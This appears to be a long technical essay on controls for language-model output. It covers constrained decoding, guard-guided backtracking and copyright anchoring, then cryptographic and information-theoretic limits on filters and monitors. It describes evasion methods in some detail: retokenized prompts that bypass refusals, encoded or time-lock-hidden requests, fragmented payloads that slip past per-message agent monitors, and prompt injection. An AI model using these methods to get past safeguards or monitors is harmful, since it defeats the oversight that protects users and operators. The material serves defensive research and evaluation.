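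Errors in the method's intermediate scores cancel out in the long run because each step forward has the same overall weight as the step back. The frequency of each finished text then depends only on the model's probability for it and the final verdict on it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distribution converges to the correct one if every intermediate score is within a constant factor of its true value and the final verdict is exact.

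This takes a lot of computation. In the analysis, the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the length, which for 500 tokens is 125 million before constant factors. A known refinement reduces the growth to the square of the length, or 250,000 steps. The experiments used a shortcut that stops at the first finished text. In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with ordinary score-guided sampling, while two other measures barely changed.

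The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet for safety. An estimate of 0.01 is close to a true value of 0.0001 in absolute terms, but it is 100 times too high. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can work with only a limit on absolute errors. Einbinder and colleagues report calibration as absolute errors, so their figures don't establish that a similar classifier would satisfy the theorem. The final verdict can be exact when a program can check the result, as with a test case, but only another fallible judge can assess whether instructions are dangerous. With such a judge, VGB still keeps errors from accumulating, but the judge's own mistakes remain.

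Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, tested a simpler form of backtracking that deletes a fixed number of tokens. They trained a small language model to complete sequences of brackets and collected prefixes after which it tended to make a mistake. The model completed only 33.1 percent of these correctly. When the researchers made it go back before continuing, accuracy rose with the number of deleted tokens:

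| Tokens deleted | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

The problem often begins several tokens before the error, so replacing only the last token is rarely enough. In this test, the researchers already knew where the mistakes would occur. In a second test, a trained classifier had to detect them, and this raised accuracy to 92.1 percent when the system could go back up to four times, six tokens each time.

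The benefit was smaller on more typical tasks. On 10,000 new bracket prompts, with ordinary sampling, backtracking reduced errors from about 462 to 200. When CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for Python functions, the share of distinct correct ones rose from 66.0 to 71.4 percent. With a classifier that gave random scores, the share was 66.3 percent, so the improvement probably came from the classifier's information rather than the extra attempts.

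### Checking one claim at a time

Half a sentence is hard to score for safety because its meaning may depend on the other half. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) therefore waits until the model has completed a claim. In practice, a claim is a stretch of text of some minimum length that is likely to end in a full stop or a line break. A guard model then scores the answer so far. If the risk is too high, the system deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. If the model keeps failing at the same place, the system randomly disturbs the model's internal state to make its attempts more varied.

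This method took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 if the guard model stored its earlier computations. Generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds, and the chosen answers were riskier on average. The researchers took the prompts from two collections of harmful requests and added text designed to defeat the model's safety training.

C-SafeGen also provides a certificate, which is an upper limit on the average risk score of future answers. The developer runs the finished system on a set of calibration prompts, and the guard model scores the risk of each answer from 0 to 1. A statistical formula then calculates the limit from the average score. For example, if the average over 500 prompts is 0.02, the limit is just under 0.04, with 95 percent confidence. A developer who needs a particular limit can test several settings and keep those that meet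 it, after correcting for the number tried.

This certificate is about missed risk, which the conformal calibration of value-filtered decoding leaves out. But it has three important restrictions:

- It limits an average. With an average of 0.04, one answer in 25 could have a risk score of 1.
- It measures risk by the guard model's scores. If the guard model gives a dangerous answer a score of 0.01, the certificate counts it as almost harmless.
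- It applies to prompts like those in the calibration set. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of questions or attacks may invalidate it.

The paper also states that, without the random disturbances, claim-by-claim checking reproduces the conditional distribution exactly. This isn't true in general, because redrawing one claim at a time has the same bias as masking one token at a time. In a counterexample from Botta and colleagues, a model writes random bits and the only forbidden output is all ones. If each bit counts as a claim, the output whose only 0 is at the end becomes twice as likely as any other permitted output.

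### Limits that add up

The methods so far depend on predicting a verdict, and even good predictions at each step don't add up to a guarantee for the whole answer. *Anchored Decoding* provides such a guarantee by using divergence budgets, which add up across steps. The method is meant to reduce copying of copyrighted text. It combines a capable model, which may have memorised parts of books, with a weaker trusted model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, it finds the distribution closest to the capable model's that stays within a given KL divergence of the trusted model's. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, so the system only has to calculate the weight.

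Suppose an answer can have up to 500 tokens and the divergence at each token is limited to 0.02 nats, the unit of divergence for natural logarithms. The divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so it is at most 500 × 0.02 = 10 nats.

The main theorem uses ordinary KL divergence, which is an average over answers. To see what 10 nats allows, let q be the probability that the trusted model writes a certain text and P the probability under the control. The theorem then implies:

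P × ln(P ÷ q) + (1 − P) × ln((1 − P) ÷ (1 − q)) ≤ 10

If the trusted model would write the text once in 22,000 attempts, the total alone permits the system to write it every time (P = 1). For a long passage, the limit is tighter but still not very reassuring. For example, the trusted model would almost never write a 100-token passage if it chose each token with probability 0.135 (2 nats per token), but the total would allow the system to write that passage in about 5 percent of answers.

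The algorithm is stricter than this, because it enforces the budget within each answer and not just on average. If each token gets exactly 0.02 nats, a token with a probability of 0.135 under the trusted model can rise to at most about 0.21, and the chance of 100 such tokens in a row is still negligible. The actual method saves unused budget for later tokens, but 10 nats could force only about five of these tokens. So a budget this small prevents long verbatim copies of text that is unlikely under the trusted model.

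The experiments used much larger budgets, from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, for totals of 20 to 4,000 nats. At 3 nats per token, the system can reproduce with certainty any passage in which the trusted model gives every token at least a 5 percent chance. Over much of this range, the theorem therefore guarantees little about copying, and the evidence that the method works comes from tests.

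Those tests are encouraging. The researchers used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and paired Llama 3.1 70B with a trusted model of 1.8 billion parameters. At settings that removed at least three quarters of the difference in copying between the two models, 53 percent of the factual claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9 percent for the trusted model alone. Generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the large model. Copying usually began early in an answer, so the method starts with a smaller budget when the prompt looks like something the large model has memorised.

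*Anchored Decoding* also has a version that limits the largest log ratio instead of the average. With a total limit of 10 nats, no text could be more than about 22,000 times as likely as under the trusted model. That limit alone would keep the 100-token passage practically impossible. In the tests, this version's output was more fluent for a given level of protection but contained more factual errors.

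Even this stronger measure is open to objections as a definition of copyright protection. The budget covers a single answer, so a user who obtains a passage in ten pieces has ten budgets. Both models are also given the same prompt, so if the prompt already contains much of the text, the trusted model may continue it closely too, and staying near that model is then no protection. Closeness to a trusted model isn't a legal standard either, and the paper describes determining infringement as "inherently contextual".

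The paper suggests that the same mechanism could enforce safety policies, so the company might consider it for rule 4. It would need a trusted model that hardly ever gives dangerous instructions, such as one trained without the relevant material. Suppose this model gives them in one of every 10,000 answers to some prompt. A limit of 10 nats for the whole answer would permit dangerous instructions in every answer, under either measure. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 percent from this limit alone, the company would have to lower it to 0.036 nats with ordinary KL divergence, or 4.6 nats with the stricter measure. Over 500 tokens, that averages about 0.00007 or 0.009 nats per token, which would keep the assistant very close to the weaker trusted model.

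## What an adversary can still get through

An exact control holds whatever prompt a user sends, but only for the property that it checks. Someone who wants a forbidden result therefore doesn't need to break the control if they can get the same result in a form that the control permits. There are three broad ways for this to happen, depending on what the control has no access to:

| Gap | What the control lacks | Example |
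|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, other words | The meaning of the text | An answer describes the Bluefin project without naming it |
| Same content, another representation | A form in which it can recognise the content | The name appears in a code that the customer can read |
| Harmful whole, harmless parts | The other parts | Several harmless answers together identify a customer who complained anonymously |

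The Taboo experiments examined the first gap by testing whether a description still conveys an idea after the obvious words are banned. Banning exact strings doesn't close this gap, but it works well for the narrower job of keeping those strings out of the output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of protecting secrets from users who try to talk a model into revealing them. Checking the finished answer for the known secret strings prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. The check works the same way whatever the user has persuaded the model to do, and it needs only a finite list of secrets, not a list of every way to ask for them. A mask for rule 1 has the same advantages.

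### When the recipient can undo an encoding

A rule about meaning ought to treat a forbidden text and a coded version of it alike if the recipient can decode it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that a filter on output strings can't do this unless it forbids everything or nothing. Undecidability plays no part in this result, which holds even for outputs of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

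- The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user describes to its answer.
- The recipient may know how to undo the rewriting, and the filter has no way to find out which rewritings the recipient knows.
- The filter judges the output string alone.

In a slightly simplified form, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the rule permits text A and forbids text B.
2. There is a reversible rewriting that swaps A and B and leaves every other text alone.
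3. A user who asks for B under this rewriting receives A and turns it back into B.
4. The filter receives A in any case, so it can't distinguish this user from one who simply wanted A. To be sure of blocking B, it has to forbid A.
5. The same argument works for every other permitted text, so a rule that forbids one text has to forbid them all.

The proof counts a text as a violation if it could be a code for something forbidden, which is a very demanding standard. A filter that is allowed occasional mistakes can pass A, because hardly anyone who receives A will have agreed on such a swap. The user in step 3 also needs to have B already to describe the swap, so they learn almost nothing from the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and need a rewriting that works on any text. Simple rewritings of that kind tend to produce text that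 doesn't look like ordinary prose. A control could block such text, but it would also block some harmless code and data.

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, adds that the theorem doesn't cover filters that read the prompt together with the output. This exception matters for next-token controls because a learned safety score can use the prompt, which may contain the instruction to encode the answer. Word bans and grammars usually ignore the prompt. Reading the prompt doesn't help if the user and the model agreed on the code elsewhere.

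The assumption about the model is becoming more realistic as models get better at following complicated instructions. The revised paper includes an example in which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, gave unsafe answers in encoded form, and other models didn't recognise them as harmful. This shows that the gap exists outside the proof, though one example doesn't give a failure rate.

### One prompt, many token sequences

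A prompt, like an output, can be split into tokens in many ways. Software normally uses the standard split, both for prompts and for training data, but someone who can send token numbers directly to the model can choose a different one. The model then receives different tokens for identical text, and its safety training may not carry over to them.

In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tested how different ways of splitting a prompt into tokens affect OLMo 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. With the standard split, the model gave no unsafe answers to their harmful test prompts. When an automated search chose the split for each of 200 prompts, the model gave unsafe answers to 40 percent. Even random splits with 21 to 40 extra tokens produced unsafe answers in 22.8 percent of attempts. Another model judged which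 answers were unsafe, and these figures are probably somewhat too high, because when a person checked an earlier sample of 56 answers that this judge had marked unsafe, only 39 complied with the harmful request.

To find out why the behaviour changes, Wolf and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, or probes, on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. One distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, and the other identifies the topic of a harmful prompt. They trained both on standard splits only and then applied them to other splits of held-out harmful prompts:

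| Split of the prompt | Recognised as harmful | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen by the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splitting weakens both the harmfulness signal and the topic signal. Searching for an effective attack weakens the harmfulness signal much further but doesn't change the topic signal any more. So the model still has much of the information it needs to answer the request, but has lost most of the signal that normally leads it to refuse.

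The researchers then added this signal back for 80 attacked prompts that had led to unsafe answers, by shifting the model's internal state in the direction associated with refusal. The model refused 78.7 percent of them, and only 5 percent of its answers were unsafe. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. The attacked prompts therefore seem to leave the refusal mechanism intact but not trigger it. The shift isn't a usable defense, because it also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless prompts.

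Consistency training works better. A frozen copy of the model receives each training prompt split into tokens the standard way, while the model being trained receives eight random splits of the same prompt. Training penalises differences between the two models' next-token probabilities, concentrating on the splits where they differ most. This requires no safety labels, since the model only learns to behave as it already does on the standard split. The training prompts need to include harmful ones, though, because with harmless prompts alone the attack still succeeded 31.5 percent of the time.

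With both kinds of prompts, the attack's success rate on OLMo 2 fell from 40 to 2 percent, and the original probe again recognised 92.1 percent of attacked prompts as harmful. The training also had a cost. The table shows it for three models, with changes in percentage points on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval):

| Model | Attack success before | After | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
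|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 40.0% | 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.0% | 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 38.5% | 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

A drop of more than 20 points in instruction following would be a serious drawback for most products. A variant that matches internal states along the whole answer, instead of next-token probabilities, reduced the drop to about 13 points on the two smaller models.

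The protection doesn't extend reliably to other attacks. The trained OLMo 2 resisted prompts with random spelling errors, but an attack that adds text to the end of the prompt succeeded 81.6 percent of the time, up from 65.5 percent before training. Only one variant of the training made all three models more resistant to both this attack and the choice of split, and it lowered Gemma's mathematics score by 54 points.

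Wolf and colleagues varied only how prompts are split into tokens, and they prove that this leaves the best achievable training result unchanged. If training also varies how answers are split, the model learns to write nonstandard tokens. One model trained that way wrote them at a rate of 0.42, compared with less than 0.001 for models trained on varied prompts alone. Such a model would easily get past a ban that lists only the standard tokens for a word.

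The hypothetical company can prevent this attack much more simply by accepting only text and splitting it into tokens in the standard way, so that customers can't choose the tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can still choose them. In either case, the attack doesn't affect a mask for rules 1 or 2, because the mask follows the characters that the model writes. It threatens rule 4, where the company depends on the model's refusals and perhaps on a classifier that reads its internal states.

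### Permitted answers that combine

Controls usually judge one answer at a time, but a user can combine several answers. Suppose the company's assistant may discuss complaints as long as it doesn't identify the customers who made them. If one answer gives a complainant's postcode, another the date of birth and a third the occupation, each detail could fit many people, but the three together may fit only one. Glukhov and colleagues use the term "mosaic prompts" for attempts to exploit this, and argue that no filter on single answers can stop them in general. The user can ask for each detail in a separate conversation, so the filter never has all the details at once.

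The user has to know how the parts fit together and which permitted questions will produce them. This can make the method useless. For example, any forbidden text can be built from letters, but a user must already know the text to put them in order. The method helps most when the parts are hard to produce and the arrangement is easy to find out. The need for skill is an obstacle in some cases, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model itself might explain the arrangement. Their revised paper also cites researchers who used a similar division of work to produce phishing attacks quickly and cheaply. These examples are a reason not to rely on users' lack of skill as a safeguard.

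As a remedy, Glukhov and colleagues propose letting the system return only pre-approved templates. A template for an email assistant might read "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] about [topic]". The model or a classifier picks the template, and the system stores the slot contents separately, so that other software can check or use them without passing them to another language model. People can review every template, and an encoded message is very unlikely to match one by chance.

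Like the company's list of 50 approved replies, templates limit the system to saying what its designers foresaw. If the developer also restricts prompts to templates and removes randomness from the model, a lookup table could replace the model. Templates also don't fully solve the problem of combination, because someone would have to review every combination of permitted answers, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

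Even when a model can only choose from a short list of replies, its choices can carry information. In the most extreme case Glukhov and colleagues consider, a system has only two permitted replies. If the model cooperates with a user's instructions, each reply can convey one bit of a forbidden text. With 50 approved replies, each could convey at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A text of 8,000 bits (about 1,000 characters in a simple encoding) would take more than 1,400 replies. This would be slow and easy to notice, and the company could stop it by limiting how many requests a customer can make or by screening the instructions.

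### How much a detector can learn from one fragment

Systems of AI agents that pass messages to one another face the same problem of combination, but there the software itself may assemble the parts. Developers often have a monitor check each message or action separately. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what any such monitor can detect.

Let H(o) be the probability that a fragment of a harmful whole appears to the detector as o, and B(o) the same probability for a harmless fragment. The detector raises an alarm for o with some probability a(o) between 0 and 1. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful fragments that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones:

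true-positive rate = sum of a(o) × H(o)

false-positive rate = sum of a(o) × B(o)

difference = sum of a(o) × (H(o) − B(o))

The difference is largest if the detector raises the alarm whenever H(o) is greater than B(o), and never otherwise. The sum then consists of the positive values of H(o) − B(o), which add up to the total variation distance between harmful and harmless fragments. No detector can achieve a larger difference, however much data or computing power it has.

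If the distance is 0.02 and the developer accepts false alarms on 5 percent of harmless fragments, the detector catches at most 7 percent of the harmful ones, compared with 5 percent if it flagged fragments at random.

Checking more fragments catches more attacks, but it also stops more harmless text. Suppose the harmful whole has three fragments and the monitor stops everything if it flags any of them. It then catches at most 3 × 7 = 21 percent of the attacks. If the alarms are independent, it also stops about 14 percent of harmless groups of three, and it would stop about 64 percent of harmless groups of 20. Most of the additional detections come from raising more alarms, because the monitor still has very little evidence about each fragment.

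The bound applies only when harmful fragments look like harmless ones, and dividing a harmful text doesn't always achieve this. Hu and Wang tested a trained detector that comes with AgentDojo, a public set of tests for attacks on AI agents. They measured how often it gives a harmful fragment a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. This rate was 0.82 to 0.84 when the fragments still contained suspicious material, and about 0.50 once each fragment looked like ordinary output from a tool. Joining the fragments into one long text didn't help, but a monitor that checked whether they could fit together into a single object reached 1.000.

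In a second set of tests, three agents each contributed a harmless-looking report, and a final agent assembled a hidden program from them and ran it. With no monitor, or with monitors that checked single fragments or followed visible data paths, the attack succeeded in 58 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. For one of these models, the researchers also tried giving the monitor more to work with:

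| What the monitor could use | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Single fragments | 0 |
| All fragments as written | 0 |
| All fragments and a set of standard decoders | 0 |
| All fragments and a language model's attempts to reconstruct the program | 6 |
| All fragments, with a trained attack detector | 10 |
| The assembled and decoded program | 50 |

A monitor with a wider view can recover the signal, but only if it sees the text in a form in which the harm is recognisable. One monitor did this, but it knew which family of codes the attack used, so Hu and Wang describe it as an upper limit on what monitoring could achieve, not as a defense that developers could install. Another monitor, which looked for code in the assembled text without decoding it, ranked harmless programs as more suspicious than the attack.

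The experiments also don't rule out that some detector working on single fragments could have succeeded. The researchers didn't measure the total variation distance, and a score near 0.5 shows only that one detector failed. In a related test, a simple check for code within each fragment separated attacks from harmless traffic perfectly, because each fragment contained a piece of the program.

The bound means that the company can't protect the complainant's anonymity with a better classifier for single answers. If the three revealing answers look like any other answers about complaints, the control has to depend on what the customer has already learned.

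### When the filter has less computing power

A filter can also fail when it has the complete text and the harmful and harmless versions do differ. The difference may take longer to find than the filter has time for. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove two results of this kind, one for filters on prompts and one for filters on outputs. The proofs rely on two standard assumptions from cryptography:

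- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse, except with negligible probability.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes about t steps, which have to happen one after another. An algorithm with much less time learns nothing about the solution, even if it runs on many computers in parallel.

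In the best-known time-lock puzzle, the solver must find the result of squaring a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step, where n is the product of two primes. For example, with n = 7 × 11 = 77, a starting number of 2 and t = 10, the squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are too large for anyone else to find in practice.

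The result on prompts begins with any source of harmless prompts that has enough variety. Ball and colleagues show that there is a language model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful output, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The argument has four steps:

1. Writing a prompt involves random choices. The researchers construct a way of making these choices that lets a reader work out afterwards, from the finished prompt, which random bits produced it.
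2. The adversary replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request that only the puzzle's solution can decrypt, both in a form that looks random to any fast algorithm.
3. The result reads like an ordinary prompt. A fast filter that could recognise it would also be able to distinguish the puzzle from random bits, which contradicts the assumption.
4. The model recovers the bits, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

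This goes further than the theorem about encodings in two ways. The user and the model don't need to share a secret, and the encoded text looks like normal prose, so blocking strange-looking text wouldn't help. The variety matters because the message is hidden in the random choices. Customers who could only pick from a menu of 20 questions would have no room to hide a message.

The result on outputs depends on a different imbalance. The filter may even have more computing power than the model, but the harm depends on what happens after the output is released, when there is far more time for computation than the filter has. For any harmless model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's outputs contain a puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve, and the measure of harm depends on the solution. No efficient filter can distinguish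 these outputs from the harmless model's.

This matters only when it is hard to tell whether an output is harmful. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not undermine an exact ban on "Bluefin" or a fixed grammar of read-only queries. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that saves costs by subtly recommending that a company turn away certain kinds of clients.

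The theorems are narrower than Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests in reporting that, according to the new argument, systems like these "can never be completely safe". Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state that the result on prompts requires a filter that uses substantially less computation than the model. The model in the proof also has the puzzle-solving routine built into it. The theorem therefore shows that no such filter works for every possible model, but one may still work for a particular model. It doesn't establish how often a filter will fail in ordinary use.

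Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, that the model they construct may be contrived. But they say that weaknesses that first seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through Ethereum smart contracts. The earlier version also has variants in which the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key of its own. These defeat every prompt filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters more powerful than the model, but someone has to build this cooperation with the attacker into the model. The variants are most relevant to a company that uses a model from a supplier it doesn't trust.

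The later version adds small experiments in which two small guard models let through a considerable share of known attack prompts, and in most cases let through more when the prompts were encoded. In two examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decoded an encoded prompt and answered it. These tests used simple codes rather than time-lock puzzles, so they don't confirm the theorem, but they show that a capable model can act on a request that a weaker filter fails to recognise, and that evasion took little effort here.

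Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires about as much computing power as the model uses, and access to the model's architecture and weights. The theorems only partly support this, because they show that prompt filters with less computing power than the model and no such access can fail, but not that filters with that much computing power and access will succeed. An output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model.

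Reading a model's internal states is still a promising way to narrow the gap. A model that has decoded a hidden request must represent it in some form to act on it, and a control that reads those states might detect the request without having to decode it again. The classifier in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which stopped nearly all harmful answers in open-weight models, is evidence that internal states can contain a usable signal. But the probe in the retokenization study, which also read internal states, missed more than two thirds of the attacked prompts until the researchers retrained the model.

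## Testing the control, placing other checks and wording the claim

The company has to test even a control that has been proved exact, because the proof covers only the control's design. The implementation that the company runs has a particular vocabulary, grammar file and length limit.

### Testing the mask without the model

A mask for rule 1 or 2 depends only on the text so far, so a tester can check it without running a language model. The tester feeds it a finished text one token at a time and records whether it would have allowed each token. The mask should allow every token of a valid text and block at least one token of an invalid text. The test should use the deployed model's vocabulary, because a grammar engine's accuracy can vary with the vocabulary. When Li and colleagues compared engines in this way, LLGuidance handled every Java sample correctly with the vocabularies of Llama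 3 and Qwen 2.5, but only 94 percent with Gemma 3's.

The valid samples should come from outside the project, such as queries that the company's staff have written. Li and colleagues found that a borrowed SQL grammar couldn't parse the operator "not". A mask that followed this grammar perfectly would block ordinary queries, and samples already filtered with the same grammar would never reveal the problem.

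The tester can make invalid samples from valid ones by changing a verb, dropping a bracket or cutting the text short. The shortened samples test for errors like the end-of-sequence bug that Bhat and colleagues found.

Another test is to split the same text into tokens in different ways, such as "12" as one token or two, and compare the masks. An exact mask is the same either way, apart from any allowance for the length limit, so this test doesn't require knowing the right answer.

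"Bluefin" has only 8,192 combinations of capitals and splits, so the tester can try them all, with and without a space in front and after various other texts. The tester should also check that the control allows similar but harmless words, such as "bluefish". The company should then write down which forms it has decided not to cover, such as the name with a space in it, so that nobody assumes they are covered.

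### Testing with the model

To measure over-blocking, the company can have the unrestricted model answer a few thousand ordinary requests, run the answers through the mask, and have someone review every block. Customers won't report most wrongful blocks, because the model writes something else that the mask allows.

Measuring how the control affects quality requires a paired test, in which the system answers the same requests with and without the control and a judge scores whether each answer fulfills the request. The control can raise or lower quality. In Li and colleagues' tests, a 270-million-parameter Gemma model produced the right JSON object 28.3 percent of the time without control, 29.3 percent with a general JSON grammar and 56.6 percent with a grammar for the specific schema. A strong model has less room to improve, and the TypeScript and TOML experiments showed how far its quality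 can fall.

The length limit should have its own test, with the limit set low enough to cut answers off. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI promises valid JSON only if the response contains no refusal and is not interrupted. The interface has a field for refusals and another for interruptions, but in the forum thread *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer reported that GPT-5's responses never included a reason when the token limit had ended them. The company's software should therefore also parse every output itself.

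Finally, people who know the ban list, the grammar and the filter's threshold should try to defeat the control, since an attacker may learn these too. They should aim for the result the company fears, such as learning what the secret project is, and not just try to get a banned string past the mask.

All of this is easier if the log contains the token sequence, the probability that the mask removed at each step, the way the output ended, and the versions of the model, vocabulary and grammar. The faults then look quite different:

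| Fault | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The mask allows a forbidden text | A finished output that a separate search or parser rejects |
| The ban misses a spelling | The banned name in the decoded text, often from an unusual token sequence |
| The mask lets the model into a dead end | A step with no allowed token, or long runs of spaces and line breaks |
| The mask blocks permitted text | A valid output, but a step at which the mask removed most of the probability |
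| Quality has fallen | Normal endings, with more repeated requests from customers and lower scores in paired tests |
| The limit cut the output off | No end-of-sequence token, an unclosed quotation mark or a missing bracket |
| An attack succeeded | Perhaps nothing unusual, or many similar requests from one customer |

Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* (2025) lists repeated line breaks as a symptom of broken JSON too, so the same symptom can have more than one cause.

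### Errors per token, per answer and per attack

For a learned filter, the tests yield an error rate, and a tiny rate per token can be a considerable one per answer. Suppose the filter wrongly passes a dangerous token once in 100,000 tokens and the misses are independent. The probability of at least one miss in a 2,000-token answer is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0198

That is about 2 percent of answers, or 200 a day for an assistant that writes 10,000. To keep the rate to one answer in 1,000, the filter could miss no more than one token in two million.

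Real misses probably cluster, because an answer that has gone wrong once is likely to go wrong again. If they came in groups of ten, only about 0.2 percent of answers would contain any. But misses may also cluster on certain requests, and the share of answers to those requests that contain a miss could be far above 2 percent.

Counting whole answers directly is therefore better. If a share p of answers break the rule, the probability of seeing no violation in 3,000 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1 percent, this is just under 5 percent, so 3,000 runs without a violation support the claim "below 0.1 percent" with 95 percent confidence, but no stronger claim. After n runs without a violation, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3 ÷ n, so showing that violations are rarer than one in a million would take about three million such runs.

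The runs also have to be independent. A tester who samples 100 answers to each of 30 prompts has 3,000 answers, but if the outcome depends mostly on the prompt, they count as only about 30 independent runs and support a limit of 9.5 percent. If the judge detects only 80 percent of violations, the limit after 3,000 independent runs with no violations detected rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent.

The 2 percent and 0.1 percent figures are averages over some mix of prompts, so they don't apply to an attacker, who chooses the prompt. If one way of phrasing a request defeats the filter every time, the failure rate for anyone who knows it is 100 percent, although 3,000 ordinary prompts may not include it once. An attacker with no special knowledge can still keep trying. At 0.1 percent per attempt, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and a real attacker also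 learns from the failures.

Running more ordinary prompts doesn't help with this. The company should report the trials by informed testers separately, including the number of attempts, the time spent and what the testers knew. These trials show that what the testers achieved is possible, but they can't rule out that someone could achieve more.

### Scoring whole conversations

Counting answers also misses harm that builds up over several answers, each of which may contain too little evidence for any detector. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scores monitors on a set of about 6,200 whole conversations between a user, an AI agent and its tools. The benchmark covers two threats. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction arrives in something the agent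 reads, such as an email.

A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 has no evidence behind it, and one at message 71 comes too late.

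The table shows the percentage of harmful conversations that each of four monitors flagged at all, and the percentage flagged within the window, with false alarms allowed on at most 10 percent of harmless conversations. All four use the same Gemma model.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: flagged | In the window | Injection: flagged | In the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
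| Everything so far, for the intent of the tasks | 95.6 | 16.6 | Too many false alarms | – |
| Everything so far, for the agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Quotes from everything so far, picked out by a first model call | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

Reading the whole conversation helped against decomposition attacks, but a monitor that looked for harmful intent was useless against injections, where the user's requests are innocent. Judging the agent's actions worked against both. The timing figures somewhat overstate performance because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the test data. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share of decomposition attacks that the Gemma monitors flagged in the window was about 12 percentage points lower on average.

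Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm could still prevent the harm, and many of these alarms were about preparatory steps. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points. But a monitor that reacts to how a conversation sounds will also interrupt harmless ones. On most models, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of conversations in which the agent had immediately refused the harmful request.

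In ordinary use, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches 94 percent of attacks and flags 10 percent of harmless conversations raises more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one. The company would need a much stricter threshold, and would catch fewer attacks. The results also don't cover deliberate evasion. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't measure robustness to an intentional adversary. A single model also wrote all the agents' messages in the benchmark.

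### Choosing among finished answers

The company can let the model finish, check the complete answer and try again if the check fails, instead of steering the model token by token. This works well when the check is exact. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* tested this method on 9,558 real JSON schemas, using each validation error as feedback for the next attempt. The method covered 95 percent of the schemas, while some popular masking tools covered about half. It typically took one to three seconds longer per schema.

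With a learned safety score, trying more answers can make the result worse. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study a common setup in which the model writes N answers, a safety filter removes those it classifies as unsafe, and the system returns the remaining answer that a separate quality model scores highest. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned answer is unsafe despite having passed the filter.

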